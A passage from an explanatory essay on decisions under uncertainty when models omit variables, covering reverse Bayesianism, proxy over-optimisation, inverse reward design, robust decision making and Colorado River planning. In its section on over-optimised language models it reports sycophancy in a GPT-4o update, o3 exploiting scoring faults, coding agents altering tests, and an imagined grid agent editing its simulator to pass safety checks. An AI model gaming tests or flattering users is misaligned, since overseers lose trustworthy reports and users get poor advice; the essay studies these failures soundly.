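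The difficulty comes when evidence arrives. Suppose the battery loses far more charge than expected, a result with a 1 in 1,000 chance if the model is right. To apply Bayes' rule, the engineers also need the chance of that result if "something else" is true. If they estimate 10%, the probability of "something else" rises from 5% to 84%. If they estimate 0.2%, it rises only to 9.5%. "Something else" doesn't describe any particular cause, so it gives them no basis for choosing between these estimates. The formula for faulty arguments has the same gap in the term *P*(*X* | not *A*).

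Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that the catch-all is well defined. "None of the above" means every possibility not on the list, and a person who cannot describe some possibilities has no clear idea of what "every possibility" includes. They accept that people often hold beliefs about vague propositions, and object mainly to the claim that every rational person must have a catch-all. An engineer can avoid much of this problem by defining the catch-all as "a logged incident that fits none of our current categories". A clerk can tell whether such an incident has happened, and Turing's method can estimate its probability.

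### What a newly noticed possibility should change

Someone may eventually think of a possibility that the model left out. Bayes' rule covers learning that a listed possibility is true or false, but not adding a new one to the list. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose making room for the new possibility by reducing the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. One of their examples is Columbus, who could consider the chances of reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not of finding a continent he had never heard of.

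The robot's model had "clear" at 90% and "blocked" at 10%. If the engineers give trenches 2%, the other two share the remaining 98% in the same nine-to-one ratio, so "clear" gets 88.2% and "blocked" gets 9.8%. The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. If the engineers later ruled out trenches, Bayes' rule would restore the original 90% and 10%.

The rule doesn't determine the 2%, which must come from elsewhere. Steele and Stefánsson also argue that the old ratios should sometimes change. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they are planning your surprise party. You have seen nothing new, but an affair should now seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because the party would explain the lie. The robot's engineers could face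 a milder case. When they think of trenches, they may also realise that water companies park vans beside them, which makes "blocked" more likely relative to "clear".

A defender of Karni and Vierø could split this into two steps, first adding the new possibility with the ratios fixed, then revising the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be odd, since no new evidence prompts it. They accept the rule when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, and it is probably best used that way. The rule gives the engineers a sensible default, but they should first ask whether the discovery is evidence about the other possibilities on the list.

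People who discover an omission might also lose confidence in their original figures. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) shows how even a slight doubt can matter. Someone might be 99% confident in one set of odds and 1% confident in a rival set. If a new possibility can fit into the favoured set in 100 equally plausible ways, each version gets 0.99%. If it can fit into the rival in only one way, that version keeps the full 1%, so a person who adopts the single most probable version will switch to the rival. This depends on choosing one version outright, since averaging over all of them would leave the original odds almost unchanged.

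### Whether every uncertainty has a number

These methods all produce probabilities, but some economists deny that every uncertainty can have one. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes gave as examples the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, and the place of private wealth in the society of 1970. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for these, and that "we simply do not know". Milton Friedman rejected Knight's similar distinction between risk and uncertainty, and wrote in the 1960s that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". In 1987 Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell argued that Knight had agreed with Friedman all along, which Kay dismisses as rewriting history.

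Friedman's side relies on a betting argument that Keynes's Cambridge colleague Frank Ramsey devised in the 1920s. Suppose a manager at the robot firm will pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if the council bans pavement robots, and $6 for another worth $10 if it doesn't. Someone who sells the manager both tickets collects $12 and pays out $10, whatever the council does. If the manager will instead sell each ticket for $4, someone who buys both makes a sure $2. The manager can avoid a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $10, such as $3 for the ban ticket and $7 for the other. Similar bets show that the prices must follow all the usual rules of probability, so a manager who sets these prices is behaving as though the chance of a ban were 30%.

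The argument works only if the manager will both buy and sell at the same price. A manager who knows little about the council could offer to buy either ticket for $2 and to sell either for $8. Nobody can make a sure profit from those prices, which correspond to a range from 20% to 80% rather than a single number. Kay and King go further and say that rational people refuse most bets, partly because whoever offers one probably knows more than they do. This is good advice about when to accept a stranger's bet, but it doesn't show that a person can't have a degree of confidence.

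Kay also calls it meaningless to say there is a 70% probability that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, since it either is or isn't. The Bayesians have the better case here, because if someone gives 70% to a hundred such statements and about seventy are true, their 70% is useful to anyone who has to rely on them.

The betting argument is weakest for possibilities that nobody has thought of. Schipper points out that someone who has never thought of an event has no price for either side of a bet on it, whereas someone who gives it no chance would gladly stake everything against it. Before anyone at the firm had heard of trenches, the engineers had no opinion about them to turn into odds. They could still have priced a bet on "an incident of a new kind", because they could estimate the frequency of such incidents from their log. There was no such log for Keynes's examples of war and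 the price of copper.

People who decline to put a number on a probability still have to decide. Suppose buying a new fleet of robots would earn the firm $2 million without a ban and lose it $3 million with one. Buying pays on average only if the chance of a ban is below 40%. Directors who buy are acting as if it were, even if they fully agree with Keynes, and this is much of what Friedman meant. But they need to judge only whether the chance is above or below 40%. If they can justify only a range of 20% to 80%, comparing average returns won't settle the decision, and they will need one of the decision rules that work without probabilities.

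## What happens when a machine optimises only the listed variables

Turing's estimate of unseen kinds of incident holds only while the source of the incidents stays the same. A machine that searches for the best action can change that source by moving into situations that rarely arose when people made the choices. A missing variable therefore does more damage in a machine that optimises than in a program that only predicts.

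### Speed and care

Suppose a delivery robot has 10 units to divide between speed, *s*, and care, *c*. The firm wants both, with diminishing returns, and the true value of a setting is ln *s* + ln *c*. The engineers can easily measure speed but can barely measure care, so they tell the robot only to maximise *s*. Speed is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for everything the firm wants.

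A forecaster could leave out care and lose little accuracy. If human couriers have always divided their effort roughly evenly, the forecaster can take *c* to be 5 and predict a value of ln *s* + ln 5. This prediction is never wrong by much more than 0.2 as long as the couriers keep their speed between 4 and 6, but the robot does not stay in that range.

| Speed *s* (the proxy) | Care *c* | Forecaster's prediction | True value |
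|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.9 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.9 | −2.3 |

Each further nine after the decimal point adds almost nothing to the speed but lowers the true value by another 2.3, without limit. The forecaster's formula is most wrong where its prediction is highest. Couriers rarely work at those speeds, but the robot chooses them.

Early tests may not reveal the problem. If the robot starts at *s* = 2, where the true value is 2.8, every increase up to *s* = 5 raises the true value. Engineers who stopped testing there would conclude that faster is better.

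In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may get a terrible result that fully satisfies the stated goal. Russell compared this with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

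One reason is that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, a point made in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* on the website If Anyone Builds It. In linear programming, the objective and all the limits are straight-line formulas. If a best solution exists and the permitted region has corners, at least one corner is a best solution. For a robot that maximises speed, that corner is *s* = 10 and *c* = 0.

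Russell's word "often" is important because, as *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out, his claim is less obvious when a system only has to bring variables to plausible values. A robot that needs to make 20 deliveries a day, and gains nothing from a 21st, can work at an ordinary speed. But if it tries to make its 20 deliveries as certain as possible, it again has a reason to go to extremes, such as pushing aside anything that might delay it.

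### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete objective is certain to do harm. In its model, people value *L* attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. The designer gives the machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising its score on that objective as far as it can.

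If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute that the designer left out will be at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could give up a little more of that attribute and gain a little more of one it was told to increase. That may still be an acceptable outcome, so the main theorem adds two conditions under which the true value falls below any level one cares to name:

1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. More exactly, for every level of value, the set of possible states that are at least that good is closed and bounded.
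2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The result holds for any method of optimisation. Without the first condition, a machine could pursue some proxies for ever while the true value kept returning to an acceptable level. The speed and care example fits the theorem because ln *c* falls without limit as *c* approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and its designers tell it to maximise only revenue and engagement. The total can rise to 20, when all four scores are 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being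 reach zero. The loss stops there because the squares of negative scores would also count towards the limit of 100, so the example does not show the unlimited loss in the theorem.

Setting a minimum for the omitted attribute limits the damage in the same way. If the manufacturer fits the robot with a limiter that keeps care at 2 or more, the true value can't end up below 2.8, however much the robot optimises for speed.

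The theorem also does not apply when pursuing the proxy also produces the omitted good. Suppose careless robots crash, so that the number of completed deliveries is proportional to *s* × *c*. If the firm rewards completed deliveries instead of speed, the robot will choose *s* = *c* = 5, which is the true optimum, even though the reward does not mention care. This is the most attractive way to avoid the problem, but the firm has to check that careless robots do crash. If they only frightened pedestrians, they would lose no deliveries.

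### Changing the goal in time

People can also revise the objective while the machine is running. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value that a small increase in it adds per unit of resources used. At *s* = 2 and *c* = 8, the sensitivities are 1/2 for speed and 1/8 for care, so the firm should ask for more speed. At *s* = 5 they are equal, and it should stop asking for more. If the engineers check each time the speed has risen by 4, their first check comes at *s* = 6, where the value is 3.2, up from 2.8 at the start. If nobody checks until *s* = 9.9, the value will have fallen to about zero.

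This guarantees an improvement only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with how often people check. The machine must also be efficient, meaning that it never gives up more of an omitted attribute than it needs to. If it could destroy much care for a tiny gain in speed, the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately.

Another approach is to forbid the machine from changing anything its objective doesn't mention. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. A robot with *s* = 2 and *c* = 5 still has 3 units of its budget to spare, so it could raise its speed to 5 without reducing its care. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. Revising the goal works only if people notice that something has got worse. If the robot's whirring wakes people at four in the morning and nobody complains, the firm has no reason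 to change the goal.

Engineers who notice that the objective omits something may add a reward for it, but a small mistake in that reward can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which the designer slightly rewards something that is useful only as a means to the real goal. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for a delivery that takes 40 minutes, or 2.5 points per minute. To keep its battery from running out, the engineers add 5 points for each minute it spends on the charger. The robot now scores best by never leaving the charger. This happens only because deliveries are slow; a 10-minute round trip would earn 10 points per minute, and the robot would score best by making deliveries.

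### Mortgage lenders and the variables investors could see

People can also exploit the variables a model leaves out. In the years before the financial crisis, American lenders bundled more and more of their mortgages and sold them to investors, a practice called securitisation. Investors judged the loans with statistical models that used "hard" information, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the price of the house. A loan officer could also gather "soft" information, such as whether the borrower expected large bills soon.

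Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied loans to riskier borrowers issued between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the variables they reported to investors. According to their 2009 working paper, a model fitted to the earlier years then predicted too few defaults. The model went wrong for borrowers with low credit scores, little documentation and large loans relative to the price of the house, because soft information matters most for them.

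Suppose, as an invented example, that half the applicants with a given credit score have secure jobs and default 4% of the time, while the other half have insecure jobs and default 16% of the time. Loan officers who ask about jobs accept everyone in the first group and a fifth of the second, so 6% of their loans default. A model fitted to those loans using only the credit score therefore predicts a 6% default rate for this score. Once the officers stop asking about jobs and accept everyone with this score, the true rate rises to 10%, but the model still predicts 6%. If the lender then selects applicants with slightly better scores, the predicted rate might fall to 5% while the true rate is 9%, which is higher than the 6% when officers asked about jobs.

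Uday Rajan, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, said that when incentives change, "the link between the data and predicted outcomes changes". The models in this case only made predictions, which was harmless until lenders' income depended on them. Lehman and colleagues blame a separate fault, which was ignoring the chance that many loans could default together.

### Treating the goal as evidence

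In all these cases, somebody took the stated objective literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should instead treat the objective as evidence of what the designer wants, and take into account which situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths and not on grass. She scores the target, dirt and grass, and tests the robot on maps that contain nothing else. She never thinks of lava. The robot then meets some, and it reasons as follows:

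1. Alice chose her scores because they produced good behaviour on her maps. The better the behaviour that a set of scores would produce there, judged by her true wishes, the more likely she was to choose it. In symbols, *P*(stated goal | true goal) is proportional to exp(*βR*), where *R* is the true reward that the stated goal would earn on her maps and *β* measures how good she is at writing goals.
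2. Her maps had no lava. If she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care, the same scores would have worked equally well on them.
3. Her scores are therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was before.
4. The robot picks the route that does best under the least favourable of the plausible goals.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes eight. The robot considers three possible values for lava, −10, 0 and +10. The direct route is worth −14, −4 or +6, while the detour is worth −8 in every case. A literal robot, which scores lava at 0, takes the direct route. So does a robot that averages over the three possibilities, because their average is also 0. Only the cautious rule in the fourth step makes the robot take the detour, because it compares the worst cases and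 −8 is better than −14. Uncertainty about the goal doesn't change the robot's choice here unless the robot also has a worst-case rule or some other way of being cautious.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated maps in which 5% of the squares were lava. Robots that reasoned this way avoided lava far more often than literal ones, even when they received 50 numbers describing each square and had no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The program sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robots. The other robots found it harder to infer which goals were plausible from these labels than from the raw numbers.

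A robot using this method also avoids pleasant surprises, so it would walk round an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason that it walks round lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up that idea. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate goal for each of several maps, and the robot infers a single true goal from them. The designer no longer has to find one formula that works everywhere, but the method still covers only the maps somebody thought to include.

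The method also depends on unfamiliar things producing unfamiliar readings. Lava produces readings that no square on Alice's maps produced. But the delivery robot's gauge gives the same reading on a frosty morning as on a mild one, so the method would not lead the robot to treat its instructions as uncertain.

### Limiting how hard a machine optimises

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to add to an objective before a machine could safely pursue it without limit. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. The danger comes from competence. An untrained robot will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless, whereas a supremely capable robot with a randomly chosen goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome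 catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between those two cases.

Their theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ (1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))].

Here *v* is the threshold, *q* is roughly the value of pursuing a random goal, and *a* is the best chance a capable machine has of bringing about any one particular outcome. When *a* is small, the designer has to specify many safe outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable.

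With *v* = 0.5, *q* = 0.01 and *a* = one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is vastly larger, because describing even one safe outcome might take terabytes. The conclusion depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider a machine that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and argue that the burden would remain. People and language models generalise far more freely than that.

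Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a very short objective can do some good if the machine pursues it only moderately, staying close to a harmless starting policy. In a simplified version for the delivery robot, the engineers could have it maximise

*s* − (*s* − 3)²/(2*k*),

which penalises speeds far from the usual 3. The robot then chooses *s* = 3 + *k*.

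| Freedom to depart from the usual speed, *k* | Speed | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 6.9 | 9.9 | about 0 |

A moderate setting does better than either extreme. But to find that *k* should be 2, the engineers would have to measure care, which they left out because they couldn't measure it. The theorem proves that a suitable setting and proxy exist but gives no way to find them.

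### Over-optimised language models

Developers of language models often limit optimisation in this way, by penalising a model for straying too far from its earlier version or by stopping training early. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed why this helps. They used one large model in place of a human judge and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. When they optimised a language model to score well with an imitation, its scores from the imitation kept rising, but its scores from the large model rose at first and then fell.

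In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had a similar problem. The model had been trained partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave its answers. It flattered people and endorsed poor ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI concluded that the ratings had weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Trials with users had gone well, although some expert testers felt that something was off. The trials measured much the same thing as the ratings, so they could not reveal what the ratings left out.

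Some models interfere with the measurement instead of improving what it is meant to measure. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited faults in the scoring on about 30% of its attempts at a set of research tasks. For example, when METR asked o3 to write a faster program, it found and returned the answer the scoring software had already computed. Marklund and colleagues mention a 2026 report of coding agents that altered the tests their code had to pass.

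Another imagined agent runs the software of a power grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. An engineer who found these tricks could forbid them, but nobody can list every such trick beforehand, just as nobody can list every condition for starting a car.

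### Rules and judgment

A designer can also give a language model written guidance and rely on the model to work out what it implies in cases nobody listed. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, takes this approach. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, now has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

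The document, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against two opposite mistakes. Following instructions only literally makes a model least useful in cases that people did not fully anticipate. But if the model privately decides what someone "really" wants, it replaces that person's judgment with its own. When a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

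A model that uses judgment instead of a formula still relies on a proxy, which is its idea of what people want. If it pursued that proxy without checking, it could go as far wrong as the robot that maximised speed. Consulting people along the way addresses this problem, much like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of revising the goal in time. It has the same weakness, because the people consulted may not have noticed the problem either.

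According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries as well as considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's strictest prohibitions are unchanged, but regrets that users can now override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects. The concern is reasonable, because harm from an omitted variable usually first appears as a side effect.

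Anthropic relies more on judgment. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make mass-casualty weapons, but Anthropic otherwise tries to give Claude good values and explain the reasons behind them. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document, by contrast, as a set of principles and rules of action. Anthropic argues that rules often fail to anticipate situations and do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It also worries about what a model learns from a bad rule. A model that must recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

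Anthropic's constitution also argues that fixed rules make a model more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to talk the model into behaving badly. A rule can also act like the robot's speed limiter, which prevents the worst outcomes even if nothing in the robot's program covers why care matters. This is a strong reason to use rules against irreversible harms that designers can name in advance. Most firms should keep a rule that prevents one serious injury, even if it needlessly cancels fifty deliveries.

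A language model has an advantage over the eight-row table with harms that nobody has named. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including drivers' accounts of batteries in cold weather, so it may supply a variable that the engineers forgot. It would still need a thermometer or a weather forecast to detect that this morning is frosty.

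## Choosing when some outcomes are missing from the list

People and machines often have to act before anyone knows what their models omit. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under uncertainty, some of which need no probabilities. But these rules compare only outcomes that somebody has already listed, so one missing outcome can lead to a bad choice under any of them. Other methods include searching for the conditions under which a plan fails, keeping choices reversible, and having a machine assume the worst and ask for help.

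### Three rules and one table

Suppose the robot firm wants to expand into a new city. The city council may allow pavement robots everywhere, allow them on some streets, or ban them. Under plan A, the firm buys a large fleet. Under plan B, it leases a small fleet and hires couriers. Under plan C, it rents out its depot to another company for a fixed fee. The table gives the yearly profit in thousands of dollars.

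| Plan | Allowed everywhere | Some streets only | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 40 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 45 |

If the directors give the three states probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they can compare average profits. Plan A is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × (−40) = 74. Plan B is worth 65.5 and plan C 45, so A has the highest expected value.

The maximin rule, which the mathematician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is to choose the plan with the highest worst result, regardless of the probabilities. The worst results are −40, 40 and 45, so the rule selects C.

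Leonard Savage suggested comparing regrets instead. A plan's regret in a given state is the gap between its profit and the best profit available in that state. The best profits here are 100, 65 and 45.

| Plan | Allowed everywhere | Some streets only | Ban | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 85 | 85 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| C | 55 | 20 | 0 | 55 |

Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is B.

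The directors could defend any of the three choices. Expected value makes the best use of good probabilities, and it doesn't need them to be exact. If the first state stays twice as likely as the second, A remains the best plan until the chance of a ban passes about 19%, and B is best from there to about 82%. Maximin would still choose C if the chance of a ban were one in a million, giving up about $42,000 a year to avoid a loss that would almost certainly never happen. Minimax regret has a stranger fault, which is that adding a plan the firm would reject can change its choice among the others. A reckless plan D that pays 160, −100 and −100 has a largest regret of 165, so nobody would choose it, but it raises the best profit in the first column to 160. B's largest regret then rises to 90 while A's stays at 85, so the rule switches from B to A.

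### Adding a fourth column

Now suppose a common make of battery turns out to catch fire in storage, a possibility none of the directors had considered. Under plan C the tenant has filled the depot with these batteries and goes bankrupt, leaving the firm with a bill of 150. Under plan B the leased robots use these batteries, and the firm loses 60. Under plan A the robots use another make, so the firm takes customers from its rivals and earns 30.

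With this column in the table, the worst results are −40, −60 and −150, so maximin ranks A first. The largest regrets are 85, 90 and 180, so minimax regret does too. Without the column, both rules had ranked A last. Expected value had already ranked A first, but only by luck, since a fire in the other make of battery would have given A the worst result. None of the rules could account for the fire until somebody thought of it.

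Adding a column called "something else" doesn't solve the problem, because the directors would have to fill it in. If they can't say how bad "something else" might be, every plan has the same unlimited worst case, and maximin can't choose between them.

### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, set out a method for decisions in which people neither know nor agree on how likely the possible futures are. They worked at the American research organisation RAND, which calls the method robust decision making. It starts from a proposed plan and looks for the futures that would defeat it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a loop of four steps:

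1. The people involved agree on their goals, the plans worth considering and the uncertainties that could matter.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and record how each plan performs.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate a plan's failures from its successes.
4. They compare the cost of avoiding those failures with the benefit. The group then either settles on a plan or returns to the first step with a better one.

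A water wholesaler in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, used this method to revise its long-term plan. In 2005 it had decided, without considering climate change, to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures. The agency considered the plan to have failed in a future if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the futures.

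RAND had varied six uncertain quantities, and the failures depended on three of them. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into the ground had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. If any one of these didn't happen, the plan did reasonably well.

RAND then kept the plan's early steps but added a check every five years. If the gap between projected supply and demand had grown past a set limit, the agency would take corrective action. This change alone cut failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with more early spending on recycling and on storing water from wet years, which failed in 25 futures. These counts are not probabilities, since nobody knows how likely each future is.

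The search covers only the quantities in the model. If the delivery robot's engineers used it on their eight-row table, it might lead them to the market-day problem, but they would never vary the temperature, because the table doesn't include it. The five-year check is more useful when variables are missing, because the gap between supply and demand would widen whether the cause was drought or something nobody had modelled.

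The method can also expose an assumption analysts have forgotten they made. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that after a large attack Congress would pay nothing to owners without insurance. RAND varied the share of uninsured losses Congress would cover from 0 to 100%, along with 16 other quantities. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any share above zero would have reversed the two agencies' conclusion.

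### Twelve hundred futures for the Colorado River

The US government applied the same approach to the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), a draft released in January, tested plans for the river's two main reservoirs against 1,200 possible futures. The Bureau had concluded that relying on probabilities had hidden the real risks and left too little protection against drought.

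One test was whether Lake Powell would stay above a level slightly higher than the one at which its dam stops generating electricity. The Bureau also looked for the average river flow at which each plan would probably fail this test within 20 years. The flows are in millions of acre-feet a year. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.

| Plan | Futures in which the lake always stays high enough | Average flow at or below which the plan probably fails |
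|---|---|---|
| No Action | 20% | 18.6 |
| Supply Driven | 24% | 13.9 |
| Basic Coordination | 25% | 13.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 82% | 9.7 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 87% | 9.0 |

The average flow over the 20 years to 2025 was 12.7, so the first three plans would probably fail even if the river got no drier. The thresholds are more informative than the percentages because readers can compare them with the flow they expect. The other two plans protect the lake by cutting deliveries much more. Enhanced Coordination allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year to downstream users, five times the limit under No Action.

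The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how its analysts chose the futures. They combined 400 sequences of river flow from historical records, tree rings and climate models, after removing 996 very wet sequences from one source as dubious. That choice could hardly account for a gap as wide as that between 20% and 87%, but it might matter for plans a few points apart. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reports that some experts thought the range was too wet, because the flow estimates don't allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring.

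### How wrong an estimate can be

Info-gap theory, developed by the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. For each plan, it measures how far the estimate can be from the truth before the plan's result might fall below that minimum. The plan that allows the largest error is the most robust.

The directors' best estimate of the chance of a ban is 10%. Suppose they need an average profit of at least 50, and that the chances of the other two states stay in the ratio two to one. Plan A meets the requirement until the chance of a ban reaches 29%, so it tolerates an error of 19 percentage points. Plan B tolerates 55 points, and plan C never earns 50. The directors should therefore choose B. If they needed 70, B could never reach it, and they would have to choose A, which would tolerate an error of only 3 points. The more profit the directors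 demand, the less error they can tolerate.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has attacked the theory for years. In 2010 he argued in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* that its measure of robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin, and that the measure is local. Calculating it involves searching for the worst case near the estimate and widening the search only until the first failure.

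Suppose a new depot might receive anything from 0 to 1,000 parcels a day, and the firm's rough guess is 100. One design fails only between 105 and 110 parcels, because of a quirk in the sorting machine. Another fails above 120. Under info-gap theory, the second design is better because it tolerates an error of 20 parcels instead of 5, even though it fails in most of the range and the first works in almost all of it.

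Sniedovich's objection is decisive when the estimate is little better than a guess, which is the situation the theory was meant for. But a local search is sensible if the firm has good reason to think the true figure is near 100. The theory also measures errors only in quantities on the list, so Plan B's margin of 55 points on the chance of a ban gives it no protection against a battery fire.

### The value of reversible choices

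In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can undervalue a choice that people can later undo. Arrow and Fisher were thinking of wild land. If it is left alone this year, a developer can still build on it next year, but nobody can restore it once it is gone.

The robot firm faces a similar choice if it can build a permanent charging depot now or wait a year, by which time the council will have decided whether to allow robots. The depot would earn 10 in the first year. Over all later years, it would earn 60 if the council allows robots and lose 40 if it bans them. The two decisions are equally likely.

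1. Building now is worth 10 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−40) = 20.
2. If the directors wait but ignore what they could learn, they expect to build next year without knowing the council's decision. That is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−40) = 10, so building now looks better.
3. If they wait and use the council's decision, they build only if robots are legal. That is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30, so they should wait.

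The difference of 20 between the last two figures is the quasi-option value, the value of what the firm learns by keeping the choice open. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this from the option value that investment analysts use, which measures the net gain from waiting. Here the net gain is 30 − 20 = 10, which is less than the quasi-option value because a firm that waits gives up the first year's profit. If the first year's profit were more than 20, the firm should build at once.

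The OECD points out that the adjustment applies only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the council's decision were ten years away, the directors would learn nothing about it by waiting one year.

The calculation includes only the two outcomes the directors have listed, but a reversible choice can also help with outcomes they haven't listed. A firm that rents a depot by the month can leave because of a ban, a flood or a problem nobody has imagined. This is a good reason to pay extra for flexibility, though the formula doesn't give the amount. Flexibility is no use if the surprise does its damage before anyone can react. Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. A government that delays cutting emissions avoids building equipment it may not need, but it may not be able to reverse the warming.

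The Colorado plan adopted a version of this idea, mainly because the seven states that share the river could not agree. The government had intended to fix the rules for about 20 years. In its final statement of July 2026, the Bureau of Reclamation instead set broad limits for ten years and proposed to rewrite the detailed rules within them about every two years. Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, reports that this divides the conflict into smaller ones without settling any of the basic disputes. Cities and farmers also have less certainty about their water beyond the next two years. Both reservoirs had just reached record lows when the Interior Department (2026) made the plan final on 21 August. New rules in 2028 can change future releases from the reservoirs but can't replace the water already lost.

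### An agent that assumes the worst and asks for help

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent meant to avoid disasters that nobody has described to it. It works in theory only, as a piece of mathematics, and it has a mentor, such as a person, who can take over any decision. At each moment the agent does the following:

1. It considers a very large set of world-models, each of which predicts what it will observe and how much reward it will get. It gives each model a weight and revises the weights by Bayes' rule.
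2. It keeps the most probable models until their combined weight passes a threshold *β*, such as 95%, and ignores the rest.
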